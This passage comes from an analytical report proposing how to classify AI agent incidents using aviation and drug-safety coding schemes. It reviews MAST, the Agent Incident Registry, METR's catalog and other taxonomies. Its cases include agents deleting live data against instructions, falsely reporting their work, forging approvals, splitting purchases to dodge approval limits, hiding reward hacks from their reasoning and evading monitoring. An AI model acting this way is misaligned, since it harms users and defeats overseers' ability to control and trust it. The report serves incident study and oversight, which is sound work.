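The explanations are recorded separately. The events themselves make it nearly certain that the agent had enough access to delete live data and that no technical barrier enforced the freeze. Other explanations need more evidence. The agent may have misunderstood what the command would do, the instruction may have dropped out of the text it was working from, or the agent may have treated finishing its task as more important than the freeze. An investigator could add, rank or reject these explanations without changing the record of the four events.

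Under Krastins's rules, event 4 might not appear, because coders leave out emergency measures that succeeded. OGHFA's *Using “Positive” Human Factors Data*, a briefing note for aircraft operators, explains why ADREP codes only negative factors. If coders also entered procedures that had worked well, counts of procedures as a cause of accidents would be too high. The note adds that this omission makes it hard for analysts to find the actions that prevented something worse. AI records should include successful recoveries, marked as such. In the Replit case, the recovery limited the damage and showed that the agent's statement was false.

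### Acts and motives in one word

People describing such a case often say the agent lied, schemed or sabotaged the project. Each word combines an act with a guess about why the agent did it.

| Word | What the records could show | What the word adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lied | It said the data couldn't be restored, and this was false | It knew the statement was false and meant to mislead |
| Schemed | It broke an instruction and then gave the user false information | It was covertly pursuing a goal the user didn't share |
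| Sabotaged | It destroyed data it had been told to leave alone | It wanted to cause damage |

The Replit agent could have made its false statement because it didn't know how the platform's backups worked. Suppose a coder enters "lied" and an investigator later finds that the agent had relied on an outdated help page. The coder must then withdraw the event, and past totals change. If the coder had instead entered "False statement about recovery," the event would stand and only the explanation would change.

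The word "false" also goes beyond what anyone could see at the time, since nobody knew the statement was wrong until the rollback worked. But someone could test the statement by trying to restore the data, while no comparable test would have settled whether the agent meant to mislead.

Some aviation event codes include motives. ICAO's event list in ECCAIRS's *Attribute Values* includes "Sabotage" and "Unlawful entry" at an aerodrome. The Polish guidance uses event codes for an "Unintended Action" and for problems with situational awareness, which both describe someone's state of mind. Krastins's rule that coders should enter causal factors rather than consequences is also hard to reconcile with a neutral account of events.

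These exceptions don't all cause the same difficulty. Unlawful entry depends on whether the person had permission, which an airport can check, just as a reviewer can check whether a user forbade a deletion. Sabotage depends on the person's purpose, which police can sometimes establish from messages, preparations or a confession. Nobody yet has an equally dependable way to establish a model's purpose.

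### When the motive is what matters

A good objection to leaving motives out is that, in cases of deception, what the model believed may be the most important fact in the report. Better information can correct an agent that wrongly believes a backup doesn't exist, but it won't help if the agent knows about the backup and denies it. That agent may deceive people again when more is at stake. Filing both cases under "False statement about recovery" would hide the one that safety researchers most need to find.

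The record should therefore include the suspected motive, but in its own field, with the evidence for it, the reviewer's confidence, and who made the judgment. For the Replit statement, a reviewer with only the transcript might enter "may have believed it; no evidence it knew the statement was false; low confidence." If someone later found that the agent had listed the available backups a minute before making the statement, the reviewer could change the judgment to "probably knew it was false." An analyst could then search for suspected deception at or above a chosen level of confidence.

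Reviewers must be able to record "no judgment", and the published figures should include those cases. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 false statements. They find evidence that the model knew the truth in 40 cases and evidence of honest error in 260, and can't tell in the other 700. The share of knowing falsehoods could be anywhere from 4% to 74%. A developer that published only the 40 would make the share seem more certain than it is.

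Kumar and colleagues already handle a related uncertainty this way. Their registry flags 113 records in which the AI system's role is debatable, for example because a person may have taken the decisive step. Among the records coded as actions by an agent, 33% involved actual harm, or 32% if the flagged records are left out. Depending on which disputed records are included, the share could range from 27% to 42%. Because the registry marks these records, readers can see how much the result depends on disputed judgments.

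Reviewers will probably agree less often about motives than about events, just as aviation coders agree less often about causes than about events. Recording motives in a separate field won't make reviewers agree about them, so agreement on motives and agreement on events should be measured separately.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose an agent writes, "The user said not to touch the database, but I'll reset it and say the data was already gone," then resets the database and tells the user the data was already gone. Someone coding the report could treat the written sentence as an event or as the cause of what followed.

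Aviation investigators face a similar choice with cockpit voice recordings. Pouliquen and colleagues list them with flight data, radar tracks and witness statements as sources for working out the sequence of events. If a captain says "we have to land before the airport closes," the recording establishes that the captain said it and when. Investigators consider in the analysis whether the hurry caused a bad landing.

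Reports about AI models can separate events from explanations in the same way. "Stated a plan to mislead the user" is an event, which the coder can record with its time and exact wording. "Misled the user because of that plan" is an explanation, and the stated plan is evidence for it. In this case the evidence would be strong, because the agent wrote the plan before acting and then followed it in detail. A reason the agent gives only after the user complains is much weaker evidence.

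The absence of a plan in a model's reasoning is only weak evidence that the model did not intend the misbehavior. In the Google training run described earlier, more than a third of the reward hacks eventually went unmentioned in the model's reasoning. A coder who finds nothing suspicious should enter "no plan stated" rather than "no intent," because "no intent" is an inference from the text.

The record should also identify which text the coder read. Some apps show users a second model's summary of the reasoning, which can omit a plan or make a vague remark sound like one. A quotation from a summary shouldn't count as the original model's own words until someone has checked it against the original reasoning.

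## Aviation's occurrence categories and severity classes

ADREP's thousands of event and factor codes suit an investigator with months to study one accident, but finding out which kinds of accident kill the most people requires a much shorter list. In 1999, ICAO and the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of government and industry leaders, set up a joint team to write common terms. According to SKYbrary's *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*, the lack of standard terms had limited analysis and sharing, and existing schemes often had no place for hazards from new technology.

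Version 4.7 of the CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), the current edition, has 36 categories, including "other" and "unknown." Each has a code, a short definition and usage notes.

### Three categories in full

Runway excursion (RE) means "a veer off or overrun off the runway surface," and it applies only during takeoff or landing. Helipads count as runways. Coders use the category even if another event caused the excursion or the pilot left the runway on purpose. If a pilot swerves off to avoid a vehicle that shouldn't be there, the coder enters both RE and runway incursion (RI).

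System or component failure, non-powerplant (SCF-NP) covers a failure or malfunction in any part of the aircraft except the engines. The category includes software and database errors, parts that fall off, maintenance faults, and failures of a helicopter's rotors, drive or flight controls. It also covers failures of launch and recovery equipment and, for drones, of radio links and other communication systems. The coder enters only SCF-NP if the failure makes the aircraft uncontrollable, but adds the loss-of-control category if the crew could still control the aircraft after the failure and then lost control.

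Loss of control in flight (LOC-I) has much longer notes. The definition also mentions deviation from the intended flight path, but coders use the category only when control was actually lost in the air. It doesn't matter whether visibility was good or bad. The category includes:

- stalls, including those that follow deliberate practice
- wrong settings of flaps or other systems
- oscillations that the pilot causes or worsens
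- several helicopter problems, such as a tail rotor that loses its effect or a descent into the helicopter's own downwash
- hazardous deviations by a drone that has lost its radio link

Some loss-of-control events need a second category. Coders add "icing" if ice was involved, "external load" if a helicopter's external load was involved, and "abnormal runway contact" if a helicopter sank to the ground in its own downwash during a normal takeoff or landing. If a system failure directly caused the loss of control or broke a drone's data link, they enter only the system failure. If a crew flies a working aircraft into a mountain it can't see, the accident goes under controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), because the crew hasn't lost control.

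A coder enters "other" when what happened is clear but no category covers it, and "unknown" when there is too little information, for instance because the aircraft is missing or the investigation has only begun. The coder can therefore replace "unknown" when evidence arrives, but "other" normally stays until the list of categories changes.

### One crash, up to three categories

On November 4, 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo plane came off the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and the plane hit the ground. Fourteen people died, 11 of them outside the plane, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). The official coding may differ, but the published notes lead to these entries:

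| What the evidence establishes | Category |
|---|---|
| The engine came off | System failure, powerplant (SCF-PP) |
| The crew could still control the plane, but then lost control | Add loss of control in flight (LOC-I) |
| Fire after the impact affected the outcome | Add post-impact fire (F-POST) |

If the loss of the engine made the plane uncontrollable, LOC-I does not apply. Detached engine parts belong under SCF-PP and other detached parts under SCF-NP, but the notes don't mention the pylon, which joins the engine to the wing. If the pylon broke, a coder could reasonably enter both codes.

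Coding a crash under several categories lets analysts find it whether they study engines, loss of control or fires, but adding up the categories would count it more than once. CAST therefore gives each fatal accident one principal category for its statistics, much as MedDRA gives each Preferred Term a primary class. Of the 31 fatal jet accidents that Boeing lists for 2016 to 2025, six are classed principally as loss of control, six as runway excursions (in which Boeing includes undershoots and abnormal runway contacts), and only one as "other."

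An international panel, the Occurrence Validation Study Group, meets each year to assign categories to the previous year's accidents. Its members come from about 17 states, international organizations, and manufacturers including Boeing and Airbus, according to ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and DOC 9756 Amendments*. A single panel avoids much of the disagreement that separate national coders would produce. One panel can categorize all the accidents because there are only about a hundred a year. An AI database could use such a panel only for its worst cases.

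### How the list has changed

The team added eight categories between 2008 and 2013. They include bird strikes, navigation errors, medical emergencies, and a wildlife category that replaced an older one for animals on runways. The 2017 edition only amended usage notes. For example, a drone that drains its battery now belongs under "fuel." Amending a note accommodates new technology while keeping annual totals comparable.

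When a new category makes older records inconsistent with newer ones, the notes help users correct for the change. Coders filed bird strikes under "other" before 2008, and the CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team suggests recoding those records. The team also gives October 2013 as the date when passengers' medical emergencies moved out of "cabin safety events."

Simitcioglu's *ICAO update on Aviation Safety, Air Navigation and Oversight* attributes 18% of deaths from 2021 to 2025 to the bird category, behind only loss of control (22%) and "unknown" (38%). These shares depend on very few crashes. Boeing's data for the whole decade contain only one fatal accident with "bird" as its principal category.

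### Four accident totals for 2025

ICAO uses the categories to set priorities and concentrates on five: controlled flight into terrain, loss of control in flight, mid-air collision, runway excursion and runway incursion. These accounted for more than half of fatal accidents in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Only four fatal accidents occurred that year, so a single crash could change that share considerably.

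Even with shared categories, organizations can publish very different totals. For 2025, Boeing counted 36 accidents, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51, and ICAO counted 85. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) has 101. Boeing includes only jets above 60,000 pounds and leaves out those built in China or the former Soviet Union. ICAO's figure covers scheduled commercial flights by airplanes over 5,700 kilograms, while the Flight Safety Foundation includes commercial airliners of all types.

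The treatment of "unknown" makes an even larger difference to the reported number of deaths. Boeing excludes occurrences in that category, so its 2025 figures omit Air India Flight 171, the worst accident of the year. The accidents Boeing counts killed 83 people, while ICAO reports 387 deaths, 260 of them in one accident. Boeing added the 2016 crash of EgyptAir Flight 804 to its statistics only recently, after the panel moved it from "unknown" to "fire."

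An AI developer that dropped undetermined cases could likewise omit its worst incident for years.

### Accident, serious incident and incident

ADREP records severity in the occurrence class, a field separate from the occurrence category. *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists class and category as separate items in the report that states send to ICAO. Annex 13, ICAO's standard for accident investigation, defines the three main classes.

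Annex 13 defines an accident as an event between the time anyone boards an aircraft to fly and the time everyone has left, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft needs major structural repair, or the aircraft is missing or inaccessible. The definition for drones is similar but doesn't depend on boarding. Deaths and injuries don't count if they have natural causes or if people inflict them on themselves or others. Annex 13 also sets precise thresholds. For example, an injury is serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days of the injury.

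A serious incident involves circumstances that made an accident highly probable. An incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect the safety of operation. SKYbrary's *Reportable Incidents* quotes ICAO's note that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result."

This gives some odd rankings. In June 2025, a United Airlines 737 stopped abruptly while taxiing in Phoenix and one person was seriously hurt, so Boeing lists it as an accident. If two full airliners miss each other by a few meters and nobody is hurt, the event is at most a serious incident.

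Separate fields prevent this oddity from distorting the categories, as three invented runway incursions show:

| What happens | Category | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A truck crosses an empty runway, with the nearest aircraft ten minutes away | Runway incursion | Incident |
| A truck crosses in front of a landing airliner, and the pilot happens to see it and climbs away | Runway incursion | Serious incident |
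| An airliner hits the truck and needs major repairs | Runway incursion | Accident |

An analyst looking for warnings before a collision needs reports from all three severity classes. A code that merged type and severity would split those reports up, just as separate terms for mild and severe nausea would split up nausea reports in MedDRA. It would also turn 36 categories and three classes into 108 codes. Severity can also change while the type stays the same. If an X-ray the next day shows that turbulence broke a passenger's arm, the event is reclassified from an incident to an accident, but its category is still turbulence encounter.

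### How near misses become reportable

States adopted Annex 13 in 1951, but it did not require them to notify and investigate serious incidents until a 1992 amendment. This change let investigators study a failure before it had killed anyone. *30 years of investigating serious incidents* (2024), from the UK's accident investigator, the AAIB, describes the amendment as the start of a new era.

The categories also cover near misses. CFIT includes near collisions with the ground, and the fuel category includes flights that nearly ran out of fuel but never lost power. The Aviation Safety Network, which runs a public accident database, uses similarly concrete criteria for accepting incidents, such as a takeoff from a taxiway or a narrowly avoided flight into terrain. A pilot can recognize a takeoff from a taxiway without estimating how likely an accident was.

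Annex 13 has an attachment with examples of serious incidents, but states still found it hard to distinguish them from ordinary ones, and ICAO added a decision flow chart. ICAO's *Identification of serious incidents* sets out the reasoning, as does AAIA, Hong Kong's accident investigator:

1. Consider whether there is a credible scenario in which the incident could have become an accident. If not, it is an ordinary incident.
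2. If there is, assess the defenses that remained between the incident and the accident. If they were effective, it is still an ordinary incident. If few or none remained, it is a serious one.

A collision between the truck and the landing airliner was credible, and only the pilot's lucky glance prevented it. If a working alarm had warned the controller in time, an investigator could class the same crossing as an ordinary incident. Even an event on ICAO's list of examples can be classed that way if effective defenses remained.

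The flow chart still leaves room for judgment. ICAO's *Serious Incidents*, a working paper from Australia, notes that states decide for themselves which incidents are serious. Based on the mix of reports that ICAO holds, it suggests that states investigate too few of these incidents. This is fairly weak evidence, because states may investigate incidents without sending ICAO the report. Air traffic control has a finer scale that runs from serious to major to significant incidents and lower. The version in *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, from the Dutch air traffic control organization LVNL, also has a class for cases whose severity nobody could determine.

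### A draft list for AI models

The following list applies the aviation team's rules to AI misbehavior. Coders may enter several categories for one session, and they record severity in a separate field.

| Category | Definition | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Acted outside granted permission | Did something that the user, the developer or a system's owner had not allowed | A permitted act done badly |
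| Misreported its own work | Gave a false account of what it had done, checked or found | False statements about other subjects |
| Interfered with monitoring | Disabled, altered or evaded a log, monitor or review | Omitting an act from a summary, which is misreporting |
| Gamed the task | Met a test, score or instruction in a way that defeated its purpose | An ordinary failed attempt at the task |
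| Invented an approval | Attributed to someone a permission or instruction that the person never gave | Misreading a real message |
| Resisted correction | Continued after an order to stop, or hindered a shutdown or change | An order that never reached the model |
| Exposed information | Gave private data to someone who should not have it | Data that its owner chose to publish |
| Targeted a person | Threatened, attacked or pressured someone | Material that a user requested, which is misuse |
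| Other | A known act that fits none of the above | Cases with too little information |
| Undetermined | Too little information to choose a category | A known act without a category |

Claude's forged message, "Please deploy," would go under "Invented an approval," and the deployment that followed under "Acted outside granted permission." Two hypothetical cases are harder to categorize.

A purchasing agent may spend up to $500 without a manager's approval. Asked to buy 16 chairs at $50 each, it places two orders of $400, so each order is within the limit but nobody approved the $800 purchase. "Acted outside granted permission" fits, and so does "Gamed the task," because the agent followed the wording of the rule and defeated its purpose. A coder could also choose "Interfered with monitoring," because its draft definition includes the word "review" and the agent evaded a review. This would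 be a flaw in the draft, because every skipped approval would then be counted as tampering with monitors. The word "review" should be removed from the definition, and a usage note should state that approval limits concern permission.

In the other case, a finance manager has set up an agent to send daily payment reminders. A colleague tells it to stop, but it continues for three days. The agent resisted correction if the colleague had authority over it, but otherwise it may have behaved properly. The right entry is "Undetermined" until someone finds out whether the colleague had that authority. Choosing "Other" would wrongly suggest that the list lacked a category. This case also calls for a rule like the one for system failures. An agent that merely carries on after a valid order to stop should go under "Resisted correction" alone, because otherwise nearly every such case would also count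 under permission.

### How a new behavior can disappear

A coder can remember ten categories, and an office worker could probably pick one without training. The drawback is that a behavior nobody foresaw may not show up in the totals. It could be in "other," as bird strikes were before 2008, or in a category that more or less fits, as medical emergencies were in "cabin safety events." The second case is more dangerous, because a maintainer can find a new behavior in "other" by reading only the reports there, but nobody has a particular reason to reread reports that already seem well coded.

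A coder classifying the German wiki posts would enter "Acted outside granted permission" and might stop there, which would leave the more unusual part, the pooling of answers between agents, out of the counts. Aviation's "other" wouldn't help, because it is only for occurrences that fit no other category. An AI form should let coders add "Other" alongside another category, with a few words about the part that doesn't fit. When the same description keeps recurring, the maintainers can create a category for it and recode the old reports.

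Aviation coders put one fatal accident in 31 under "other", but only after many years of revisions to the categories. If an AI list had so small a share of "other" in its first year, coders might be forcing reports into categories that don't fit.

### What AI severity should measure

Harm done is the easiest basis for severity to check, but a scale based only on harm would rank an agent that deleted a company's only customer database far above one that ran the same command where a backup happened to exist. It would also put the silent reward hacks in Google's training run at the bottom, whatever they implied about later models.

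Rating severity by potential harm avoids making the rating depend on luck, but there is no obvious limit to the harm a reviewer could consider. One reviewer may imagine an agent with internet access causing a catastrophe, while another looks only at the next command. Aviation's requirement of a credible scenario helps. For AI, credible scenarios could be limited to what the agent could have done next with the tools and access it had in that session.

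A third basis is what it would have taken to stop the model. Reviewers can often determine this from the setup by checking whether a permission barrier, a monitor, a human approval step or a backup was still in place.

The best solution is probably to combine these as Annex 13 does. Harm above a fixed threshold would put a case in the top class, and the credible scenario and remaining defenses would separate the others. For an agent that tries to delete a live database, the classes could be:

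| Result | Class |
|---|---|
| A permission barrier blocks the command, and tested backups exist | Incident |
| The command runs, and the only backup, which nobody had tested, happens to work | Serious incident |
| The command runs, and the data is lost for good | Accident |

All three belong under "Acted outside granted permission," and the blocked command is a near miss that the developer should report. The thresholds, such as a sum of money or the permanent loss of another person's data, would have to be as specific as Annex 13's 48 hours in hospital.

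The aviation test should be changed for AI so that a defense counts as effective only if the model could not have disabled or bypassed it with the access it had. A flight crew normally tries to avoid an accident, so an alarm doesn't have to withstand a pilot who wants to switch it off, but an AI model may try to get around a defense.

A model that stops on its own is a harder case, because its restraint may be a reliable result of training or only chance. A rechallenge, which reruns the same situation, could show which. If the model went ahead with the action in 20 of 100 reruns, its restraint in the original session would be a poor safeguard.

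Reviewers should publish the severity class along with the scenario they considered and the defenses they counted. Otherwise, a developer that grades its own incidents could call a case ordinary because "safeguards remained," and outsiders couldn't tell whether that meant three independent barriers or a backup that happened to work.

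## Taxonomies built from observed failures of AI agents

Categories that seem sensible, like the ten in the draft list above, may not match what agents do. Several research groups have instead built their categories from records of failures, ranging from complete logs of test runs to news stories.

### MAST and failures in teams of agents

Some AI systems split a job between several agents. For example, one may plan the work while others write and check code. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied traces, the complete logs of these systems' runs. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted every kind of failure until further traces revealed no new ones. Three annotators then coded five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three such rounds, each with new traces,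 their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not recognizing that the task is finished, ignoring task requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning, drifting off the task, guessing instead of asking |
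| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early |

The shares come from 1,642 traces that OpenAI's o1 model labeled. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares are weak evidence of how often current agents fail in each way.

Most of these failures are poor work rather than misbehavior. In one trace, an agent operating a phone app didn't tell its supervisor agent what format the username needed, and the logins kept failing. MAST calls this "information withholding," but nothing suggests the agent was hiding anything. Cemri and colleagues also define a failure as a run that misses its objective, so a run that an agent passed by cheating could count as a success.

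The modes mostly describe acts, but the categories suggest causes. ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, was told to write a word game without a fixed word list but wrote one with a fixed list. Anyone can confirm that by reading the program, but the program doesn't show whether "system design" was the cause, and Cemri and colleagues also mention poor prompts and the model's limitations as possible causes. They have some evidence for blaming system design, since with the same model, clearer roles improved ChatDev's success rate by 9.4% and an added check of the overall objective improved it by 15.6%. These improvements don't establish the cause of any particular failure. ADREP coders would record that cause separately, as an explanatory factor.

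The machine coder agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, but a coder that marked every mode absent would have agreed on about 84%. This is because only about 16% of the possible labels were present, a share implied by the machine coder's agreement rate, 83% precision and 77% recall. Its kappa of 0.77 is a fairer measure, though it is also an average over 14 modes. Information withholding accounts for only 0.85% of failures. At about two failures per trace, the 21 traces in the released human-coded set would contain less than one case on average, so the test can't establish whether the model detects it.

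### Later versions and extensions of MAST

MAST has changed since its first release, and later papers don't always use the same version. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the first category "Specification Issues" and gives it 41.77% of failures, based on just over 200 traces. Comparing this figure with the 44% above doesn't show whether design failures became more common, because the category's name and the underlying data also changed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* offers a dataset of 1,242 labeled traces, 400 fewer than in the MAST paper. MedDRA users avoid this kind of confusion by recording the version number with the data.

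*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to agents that serve different people or companies, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. It derives 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs. Software did most of the tagging, and people checked the tags that mattered most. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim.

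One of their cases shows how a good result can hide bad conduct. Two agents settled a dispute over a service failure for $24,000, and the settlement passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure, and that agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also note that withholding information can be loyal or wrong, depending on whom the agent serves. An agent that keeps its client's maximum price secret is doing its job, but a compliance agent that hides evidence of a security breach is not. A coder needs the agent's instructions to tell the two apart, which is another reason to require the "intention" item in an AI incident report.

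### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, the catalog of 487 records described earlier, draws on public disclosures instead of traces. Kumar and colleagues require a source and a verbatim quotation for each record and set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. Separate fields record who acted, how the event was discovered and whether anyone suffered real harm.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
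|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 safety failures are the closest to spontaneous misbehavior, although some involve self-driving vehicles and other machines that don't use generative AI. Security tests can miss such failures. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 tests in InjecAgent, a set of security tests for agents, include an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could pass them all and still delete a user's files when no attacker is involved.

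The share of records that involve harm depends heavily on who published them. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved harm. The largest source, a security researcher's website, published 75 of these records, none of which involved harm. Leaving it out raises the share to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, because only 14 of their 170 records involved harm. None of these percentages estimates the risk of using an agent.

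The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, but many of the assistant records are vulnerability disclosures, which hardly ever involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalog the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 42% and 45%. This adjustment removes most of the apparent evidence that autonomy is harmful, but it doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless, because some of the subgroups it relies on contain only one or two records.

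The registry handles missing information well, because coders enter "unknown" rather than "none" when a source doesn't mention a safeguard. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't describe how safeguards performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487. Public accounts evidently can't supply the configuration details that an AI incident report needs.

Its checks on coding are weaker. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement figure. An independent process for correcting records was planned but not yet running when they froze the dataset in September 2026. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

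### METR's 44 incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has a smaller catalog that fits spontaneous misbehavior better. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions and excludes tests designed to elicit misbehavior. METR began the collection for a risk assessment in February and March 2026.

Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the incidents, 13 of them about one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Another 18 came from METR's evaluations, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Ranking developers by these numbers would penalize Anthropic for publishing detailed accounts, while a company that disclosed nothing could appear to have no incidents. METR's 18 were also selected, since its staff chose the most interesting from more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating.

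METR scores each incident on two scales, defined in its *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The oversight ranges from keeping the agent within the bounds of its task, through routine security and monitoring, to an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then gives a finer score within the tier, rating overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a human and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

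Unlike a scale based on harm alone, this one doesn't depend on luck. It also keeps severity separate from the quality of the evidence, whereas CLTR's single score combines them. But incompletely documented incidents still need a tier, and METR acknowledges that thin public accounts make grading harder. A confidence field would let readers distinguish incidents documented by a full transcript from those described only in a paragraph of a system card.

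Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That conclusion applies only to incidents that somebody found. It may also be out of date, since METR's *Updates* page carried a warning in October about AI systems that were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

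The word "knowingly" makes inclusion depend on a judgment about what the agent knew. A broader database would record that judgment in a separate field. METR should test its machine grader against models from other companies, because the grader is a Claude model and nearly half of the incidents in the catalog came from reports about Claude.

### Twelve ways an interaction breaks down

The strongest of the newer taxonomies is based on many more cases. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. They checked each candidate against its source reports and excluded any that lacked a real agent, an actual failure or a problem in the interaction with people.

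Wang and colleagues then checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 more incidents that qualified. At that rate, the rest of the two databases would contain about 230. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the list of categories is fairly complete for publicly reported failures, even though the collection of incidents isn't.

| Stage | Failure modes |
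|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear agent role, unclear source of information, limited visibility, insufficient control, boundary violation |
| When something goes wrong | Failure goes undetected, no time to intervene, intervention fails, no effective repair |
| Over time | Behavior drifts, delegated authority expands, user becomes unhealthily dependent |

Coders could assign several modes to one incident. "Boundary violation," which covers 261 of the 695 incidents, means an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. This group also includes the attack on matplotlib's maintainer.

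Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the total. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes. This is better evidence than MAST's because the sample is larger and the result doesn't depend on a single average. The coders relied on observable evidence rather than inferred intentions, which probably helped them agree. But they had also written the definitions and revised them more than sixteen times, so newcomers with only the codebook might agree less.

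The categories describe what users could see, stop or undo, so they are more useful for designing products than for counting misbehavior. Wang and colleagues include an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. and a driver who relied too much on Tesla's Autopilot. They also leave out near misses, because they require that an actual failure or harm occurred.

### One deleted folder in four catalogs

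Suppose a coding agent in a team is told to tidy a project but leave the archive folder alone. Its written reasoning acknowledges the instruction, but it deletes the folder and tells the user that the archive is untouched. There is no backup. The four schemes would probably record the case like this:

| Scheme | Likely entry |
|---|---|
| MAST | Ignored task requirements; acted against its own reasoning |
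| Agent Incident Registry | Agent acted; safety failure; real harm |
| METR | A tier for overreach and a tier for deception |
| Wang and colleagues | Boundary violation; insufficient control; no effective repair |

All four entries are reasonable, but nobody could add them together. MAST has no specific mode for the false statement about the archive, while METR gives it a separate score. An analyst counting how often agents lie about deleted files would have to go back to the original accounts, and for many of the public incidents no full log is available.

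### Comparison with drug safety and aviation

| Point | Drug safety and aviation | MAST | Agent Incident Registry | METR | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act or cause | Separate fields for events and explanations | Mostly acts, in categories that suggest causes | Separate fields for role, trigger and harm | Acts that the agent knew went too far | Observable breakdowns |
| Number of codes | Several, with one primary class or category for totals | Several | One role and one disclosure type, several mechanisms | Two scores | Several, plus one level of autonomy |
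| Missing data | "Not asked" in drug reports, "unknown" in aviation | Each mode is present or absent | "Unknown" | General warning about thin sources | Omits details that reports seldom give |
| Independent coding | Occasional studies | 15 traces, kappa 0.88 in the final rounds | None | Machine grader within tiers | 139 incidents, kappa 0.74–0.93 |
| Maintainer | International organizations and expert teams | Research team | Research team at a security company | METR | Research team |
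| Versions | Numbered releases or editions | Names and data have changed between versions | Dated dataset, permanent record numbers | Web page with updates | Dated snapshot of the databases |
| New terms | Open requests for MedDRA; a joint team for aviation categories | No formal route apparent | Correction process planned | No formal route apparent | No formal route apparent |

Some of the AI schemes' coders have more evidence to work from. A drug report may contain one sentence about a rash, but MAST's coders could read traces of everything the agents wrote and did. Later researchers can check each label against the same traces. The registry and Wang and colleagues' incidents lack this advantage because they depend mainly on published accounts.

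Even with full traces, coders agree less when they must choose one main failure or find where it began. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four categories and had three people choose a primary one for each run. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was only 0.62. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), agreement on a similar scale was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for the step where the failure began. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that failures were easier to judge when they left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted a report, than when coders had to assess the quality of an agent's thinking. Aviation coders also find explanatory factors harder to judge.

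Better instructions can help coders agree. *AgentRx* (2026) allows only one code for the critical failure but gives coders a checklist of yes-or-no questions for ambiguous cases. Its three annotators reached nearly perfect agreement on 30 runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) takes a safer approach, assigning every MAST mode that applies and then one primary mode, much as CAST gives each fatal accident a principal category. If the primary mode turns out to be wrong, the other codes are still on record.

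### Machine coders

A language model can code thousands of traces, and researchers can rerun it whenever the definitions change. This would solve much of the problem MedDRA has with old reports, because a taxonomy's maintainers could recode the whole archive under each new version and publish the totals for both the old and new versions. They could also measure the model's errors before using it, which is harder with hundreds of human coders at different companies.

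But a machine coder that is reliable on one question can be nearly useless on another. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), a model judged other models' work on mathematics problems in eleven languages. It agreed almost perfectly with native speakers on whether an answer was right (kappa 0.93), but its agreement was close to chance on whether the solver had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it (kappa 0.09).

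The model's low agreement with people came mainly from its original prompt, which used a broader definition and a different example from the instructions people received. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66 on that question, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. When Beesetty gave the model the same instructions as the people, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the cases where it gave a definite answer. The reasons for publishing and testing the exact wording of search prompts therefore apply to coding prompts too.

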